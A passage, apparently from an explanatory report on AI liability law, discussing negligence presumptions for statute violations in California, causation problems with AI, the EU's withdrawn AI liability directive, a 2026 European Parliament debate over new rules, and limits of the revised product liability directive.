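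This link between safety law and damages doesn't depend on product law either. In California, courts presume negligence if someone violates a statute and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. The victim still has to prove that the violation caused the injury, which is often the hardest part with AI. Export-control law helps victims much less, because it is meant to protect national security rather than individual patients.

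In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over a company's fault, including in discrimination cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development as well. The revised directive excludes much of that, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive in any case, because only natural persons can claim damage under it.
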